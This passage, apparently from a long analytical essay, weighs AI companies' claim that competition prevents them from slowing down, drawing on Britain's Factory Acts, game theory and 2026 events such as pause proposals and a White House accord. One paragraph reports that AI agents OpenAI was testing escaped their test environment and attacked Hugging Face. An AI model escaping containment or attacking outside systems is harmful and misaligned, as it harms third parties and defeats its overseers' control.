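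Anthropic doesn't estimate how many customers or researchers it would lose by pausing, and it says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The losses would depend heavily on the length of the pause, because a developer that stops training new models can keep selling its existing ones and would lose customers gradually as rivals improved. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, so it could bear a short pause in part of its work.

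Anthropic has some room to slow down. It raised $13 billion in September 2025, and a trust whose members hold no shares in the company can appoint most of its directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders could change this. But it has no older business to fund it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. This is harder to believe of Google, which could fund its AI research from advertising for years.

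Anthropic has also helped create the pressure. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and built models strong enough to give OpenAI another reason to hurry. The race would probably have happened without them, but perhaps with one fewer leading competitor. The new policy may add to the pressure. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs without publishing anything in return.

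Anthropic does best on the fourth test. It endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its new policy recommends that outside bodies decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough, without creating unnecessary work for smaller companies. If Anthropic cites its rivals as part of its reason for going ahead, it has to report what it has done to encourage regulation. But in 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken the enforcement provisions of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor later vetoed. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

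Williams and Freund think Anthropic's lobbying still falls short of what its own argument requires. A company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should push harder for it. They also list promises Anthropic could have made by itself without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left these out.

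They still prefer the new policy to keeping a pledge the company wouldn't have honoured. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Using the escape clause instead would have given it a reason to play down how much its own models added to the danger.

Competition is therefore a fair reason for Anthropic not to promise an indefinite pause while its competitors continue. It is a much weaker reason for refusing to promise a pause of a few months, and Anthropic has not shown that such a pause would ruin it. In its log of policy changes (2026), the company says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

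### A founder whom shareholders can't dismiss

Mark Zuckerberg can't say, as executives often do, that investors would replace him if he slowed down, because he controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta. Most Meta shares carry one vote, but shares in a special class carry ten, and he holds nearly all of that class. In 2025, this gave him about 61 per cent of the votes with less than 14 per cent of the shares.

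Zuckerberg has used this freedom. In 2022 Meta's virtual reality division lost almost $14 billion, and Meta's share price fell by nearly two-thirds. One investor publicly urged him to cut staff and spend less on the project. He laid off 11,000 employees, but the division lost about $16 billion in 2023 and nearly $18 billion in 2024. If shareholders had been able to dismiss him, he might have lost his job.

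Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's shareholder votes doesn't protect him from losing users or researchers to other companies. But Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so a six-month delay to a new AI model would probably hurt it less than it would hurt Anthropic. Meta has also added to the competitive pressure, for instance by offering some researchers enormous pay packages in 2025 to leave its rivals.

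Meta's record on regulation is worse than Anthropic's. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Anthropic signed it. That year Meta also set up a political fund in California to support candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. If Zuckerberg said that competition forced Meta to hurry, he would be citing a pressure that he could resist better than most and that his company has helped to maintain.

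### The race as a strategy for power

Some critics think the story of an unstoppable race is self-serving. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superhuman AI "a strategy for power". Executives warn that the technology could destroy humanity, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, and then ask for vast sums of money and little oversight. O'Sullivan thinks that by calling progress unstoppable, they mean that nobody can stop them. Each company justifies its speed by pointing to a less careful rival.

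Young also worried that people often avoid responsibility by treating processes that human beings keep going as if they were forces of nature. Like Lukács, she called this reification. For example, a chief executive who has approved his company's AI budget does this when he says that AI "is coming whether we like it or not."

Developers can answer that the race is real no matter who benefits from talking about it, because if one of five companies stopped, the other four would very probably continue. Developers can also argue that a company interested only in power would be unlikely to ask for outside bodies to judge its models. This second answer depends on whether the company still supports rules requiring such outside review when legislators are about to pass them.

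O'Sullivan doesn't show that the race is imaginary, and the developers' argument can be convenient for them and still be correct. In one of his examples, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that profit came first. It also shows that the people with formal authority over a leading AI company couldn't uphold a decision that would have hurt the company, which is roughly what the developers say about themselves.

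Schneier and Sanders argue in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* that the technology doesn't require companies to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale. American companies choose to do so because of market incentives, while Chinese developers produce smaller and cheaper models, and Swiss public institutions have built a model called Apertus as a public good. But Schneier and Sanders too doubt that pledges to scale back would work. They would rather change the incentives by enforcing antitrust law, taxing profits and making companies pay the environmental costs of AI.

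### Rents and political favour

The excuse "we had no choice" would also be weaker if large technology companies hardly competed. The economists Cédric Durand and Yanis Varoufakis argue that these companies increasingly make their money from rent. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so its owner can earn more without improving it, and users can't easily leave because their friends are there. The owner would then have slack, like Marx's innovator with a patent.

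In *The Thesis of Political Capitalism*, published in The Ideas Letter, the sociologist Dylan Riley accepts that these rents exist but doubts that they last. Microsoft Word once seemed safe because everyone else used it, but then Google Docs took some of its users. Riley also asks how Amazon's rent differs from the rent that shopping mall owners used to collect.

Riley thinks political favour matters more. In Marx's circuit, an owner spends money on commodities, including labour, and sells the product for more money. Riley describes a second circuit alongside it, in which an owner buys an asset and political influence together:

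M – (A + P) – M′

M is the money spent, A is the asset, P is the political investment and M′ is the larger sum at the end. Suppose a company spends £100 million on land for data centres and £2 million on lobbying for a tax exemption. If the exemption raises the land's value to £130 million, the company gains £28 million without producing anything. Riley dates the general pattern to about 1980, when governments began cutting taxes on capital gains and central banks came to protect share prices.

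A company that earned its profits this way would still have rivals, but they would compete for influence as well as customers. It would also help write the rules that constrain it, so its conduct on the fourth test would count for more than its complaints about competition.

Neither kind of income removes the pressure to build AI. A search engine earns something like rent while people have nowhere better to look, and a good chatbot gives them an alternative. Its owner may therefore spend that income on AI to protect it. That pressure is real, though a company defending a very profitable position can slow down more easily than one struggling to cover its costs. It can lose that advantage by borrowing. The Ideas Letter notes that technology companies now pay for much of their data-centre building with complicated debt. If a company that borrowed heavily in 2026 says in 2028 that its lenders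 won't let it pause, the first two tests may support its claim, but its own borrowing will have helped create the pressure.

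## Whether competitors can stop together

A company that would fall behind if it slowed down alone might be willing to slow down if its rivals had to do the same. The Staffordshire potters said this about children's working hours in 1863, and many people at the leading AI companies said it about AI research in 2026. The potters had a law limiting those hours by 1864, but by early December 2026 the AI companies had only a voluntary agreement with the American president.

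### Seventeen years to make a law work

The Factory Act of 1833 was the first with paid inspectors. Leonard Horner, the best known of them, did the job until 1859, mainly in Lancashire. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, judges that he and his colleagues made the law a success without ruining the British economy, as its opponents had predicted it would. But mill owners evaded the law for much of its first seventeen years.

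An inspector who walked into a mill at seven in the evening couldn't tell whether a boy at a machine had started at six that morning or at noon. According to Marx, the Act of 1844 addressed this by requiring owners to set the factory clock by a public one, such as the nearest railway clock, and to post the working hours in print. It also counted every young person's day from the moment the first of them started, so they all had to finish at the same time.

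The Act of 1847 cut the day for women and young people to ten hours from May 1848. Many owners responded with relays, calling workers in and sending them out several times over a fifteen-hour day, so that no outsider could add up any one person's hours. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in only one case. Many magistrates were mill owners. In Stockport, the inspector rejected a relay scheme that a cotton-spinner called Eskrigge had proposed for his mill. Some months later Eskrigge headed a bench of four magistrates, three of them cotton-spinners, which acquitted another owner tried for using the same scheme. Eskrigge then introduced it in his own mill.

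In February 1850 a high court ruled for the owners too, because of the wording of the 1844 Act. Workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire held threatening meetings. Some owners also complained, because mills in large towns could find enough people to run relays, unlike mills in the country. In August, Parliament passed a compromise under which women and young people worked between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals that everyone took at the same time. This came to sixty hours a week, two more than the 1847 Act had allowed. But an inspector who found a woman at her loom at seven in the evening now knew that the mill was breaking the law.

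### Who gains from a rule

Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries in 1864. The district had well over a hundred potteries, so even a pact among the twenty-six petitioners would have left out most of their rivals. The masters later also failed to raise their selling prices together, and in 1890 their workmen proposed a joint scheme in which the workmen would, in effect, coerce them into doing so.

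Businesses may also welcome a rule because it hurts their rivals more than it hurts them. Marvel (1977) argued in *Factory Regulation* that the 1833 Act favoured large steam-powered cotton mills over small water-powered ones. Water mills relied more on children, and they needed long hours after a dry spell to make up for lost time. Suppose the Act added 2d to the cost of a pound of yarn in a steam mill and 4d in a water mill. If water mills then produced less and the price rose by 3d, the steam mill would make a penny more profit on each pound.

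Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal liquor sellers and the preachers who both want bars closed on Sundays. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) finds later parallels that make Marvel's claim more believable, but expresses doubt that he proves it.

Other researchers explain the Acts differently. In 1984 the economists Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison argued that skilled men gained most, since the Acts restricted the women and children who might have replaced them. Moos (2017), in *The Political Economy of State Regulation*, treats the Acts as a response to two coordination problems, one among owners and one between owners and workers. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, found that children's share of jobs in cotton mills had already fallen significantly before the early 1830s, as more adults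 with factory experience became available. This could support Marvel's argument, because a mill that had switched to adults would lose little from a limit on child labor. It also suggests that the Act changed less than its supporters and opponents supposed.

As Elster would point out, Marvel's argument requires that the owners of steam mills both benefited from the law and helped to bring it about. Some did support the 1833 Act, but Parliament was also considering a stricter bill for a ten-hour day, so they may have preferred the Act only to that bill. The argument fits the later struggle poorly, because by then town mills were evading the law and country owners had reason to want it applied evenly.

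The potters who signed the petition owned large works, so they may have expected a law to cost their small competitors more. That motive would not make their plea false, since even a large pottery would have lost customers by going first.

### Promises that last for many rounds

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms choose each year between holding back and racing. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.

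If they expect to meet every year, each can promise to hold back until the other races, and then to race for ever. Let *w* be the weight a firm gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. The total value of each course is then

holding back: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

racing from now on: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Keeping the promise and breaking it each yield a total of 6 when *w* is 0.5. If *w* is higher, the promise is worth keeping. The weight depends on a firm's patience and on how likely the rivalry is to continue. An owner who values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's, but sees an even chance that the trade will be gone by then, has a weight of 0.45 and will break the promise.

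This result depends on the other firm being able to punish a breach. Suppose that racing for one year has a probability *q* of winning a permanent lead worth 5 a year, and otherwise leads to the usual 1 a year. The average payoff in later years is then 1 + 4*q*, and holding back pays only if

*w* ≥ 1/(2(1 − *q*))

If the chance of a permanent lead is one in two or better, no firm that discounts the future at all will keep its promise.

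Secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose a firm that races in secret has a probability *d* of being caught each year, and its rival can't work out from its own poor results what is happening. Holding back then pays only if

*w* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*)

| Situation | Weight needed to keep the promise |
|---|---|
| Every breach comes to light, and no lead lasts | 0.5 |
| The chance of detection is one in two each year | 0.67 |
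| The chance of detection is one in four each year | 0.8 |
| Nobody can detect a breach | No weight below 1 is enough |
| A breach has a one in four chance of winning a permanent lead | 0.67 |
| A breach has a one in two chance of winning a permanent lead | No weight below 1 is enough |

A law can make holding back the better choice even for a firm that cares nothing about next year. If a firm that races is sure to be fined more than 2, racing is worth less than the 3 it would get by holding back. But if only one prosecution in ten succeeds, as in Horner's district, the fine has to be more than 20.

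Much of the disagreement about AI in 2026 was about these payoffs. If racing alone might destroy the firm that does it, the payoff for doing so could be less than 3 instead of 5, and there would be no dilemma.

### The AI developers ask for a brake

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes their main argument, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

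The signatories disagreed about what to build. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he still preferred having a plan to acting in a panic.

Earlier that month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this attack when he called for slower progress that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally,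 democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. The chief scientist of his AI division had signed the July statement.

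President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In the terms of the game, he was saying that one successful breach wins everything, which would make any promise to hold back worthless. Trump also asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The Staffordshire potters are a partial answer, because they sought regulation that could have bankrupted any one of them if it had applied to that firm alone.

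At the end of September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to have technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures restricts how fast a company develops AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method.

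Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November American treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing models before release. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a policy analyst said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The talks could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without slowing AI development in either country.

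At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation. One of his proposals would bar a company for 60 to 90 days from using a newly trained frontier model in non-safety research on its successors. If a company trained two such models a year, a 90-day rule would keep its newest model out of that research for about half the year.

### Where the two cases differ

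AI has far fewer leading competitors than the pottery trade had, which ought to make an agreement easier. But American law may forbid one. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as a conspiracy to restrict output. Companies would therefore need the government's involvement, and possibly a new law, even to attempt the kind of agreement that the potters had said would fail.

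A slowdown in AI is also harder to observe than a shorter working day. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in 1963, when they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

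Embedded evaluators could make AI research easier to observe, much as the 1850 Act did for working hours. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had earlier proposed a rule that would give such evaluators something definite to check. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, it would pause the relevant work, and the other companies would pause similar work until they had adequate safeguards. This requires tests that the companies trust and evaluators who can report a failure without fear of losing their contract. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Accenture is more independent of Anthropic than Eskrigge was of his own relay scheme, but an inspector on a public salary would be more independent than Accenture.

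The same magazine calls the whole proposal a cartel, because new companies would find the rules harder to afford. This is Marvel's argument again, and how well it applies depends on the rule. Heavy auditing costs for everyone would favour the incumbents. If every company stopped at once, the leader would stay ahead, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made his proposal. But a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would slow the leaders most and give the others time to catch up.

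Foreign competition was a weaker objection to regulation in the 1840s than it is now. Mill owners defended relays as the only way to preserve Britain's industrial supremacy, but Britain had more than half of the world's cotton spindles, so a British law covered most of their competitors. An owner who lost customers to a foreign mill could also hope to win them back. Amodei estimates that American AI companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. An American law that delayed American companies by a year could use up their whole lead. Even if those companies stopped competing with each other, rivalry between the two states would continue, just as Soviet planners still faced rivalry with other states.

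Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while American companies slow down. The New Indian Express doubts this would work. It cites a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the other side sprints to overtake it. In the model, the sprint ends when the side that is behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it gets fewer chips. Chip controls could still gain time by slowing the sprint, but they may make cooperation harder to negotiate. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

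The largest difference is probably the government's position. Parliament did not run any of the potteries or cotton mills that its law would restrict. Workers had campaigned for the ten-hour day for years, and many Tory landowners supported them, partly in revenge for the repeal of tariffs on imported corn. These landowners had little to lose from shorter hours. In 2026, the president who would have to sign a law regarded his country as one of the competitors, and much of the pressure for a slowdown came from inside the AI companies.

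### What the pauses show

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. The pause shows that a leading company could briefly stop some of its most valuable work without an agreement. But OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, so it had business reasons to stop.

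Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei says no incident caused it. He announced in November that the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had said in February that it couldn't promise to pause while careless rivals continued, but it was evidently able to delay without having promised to. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead.

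Anthropic's rivals did not stop with it. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects also went ahead, and that Amodei expected them to make up for some of the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. Outsiders still can't tell how much progress it gave up. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did little to reduce what it could sell at the time. Its share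 price rose about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, but funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

A single pause also sets a company back much less than working slowly for years. A company that stops for six weeks and then resumes its old pace is six weeks behind. If it instead worked at five-sixths of its rivals' speed, it would fall two months further behind every year. The potters were asking for help with this second kind of restraint. Any of them might have survived closing for two weeks, but a ten-hour day would have put them at a disadvantage for as long as they kept to it.
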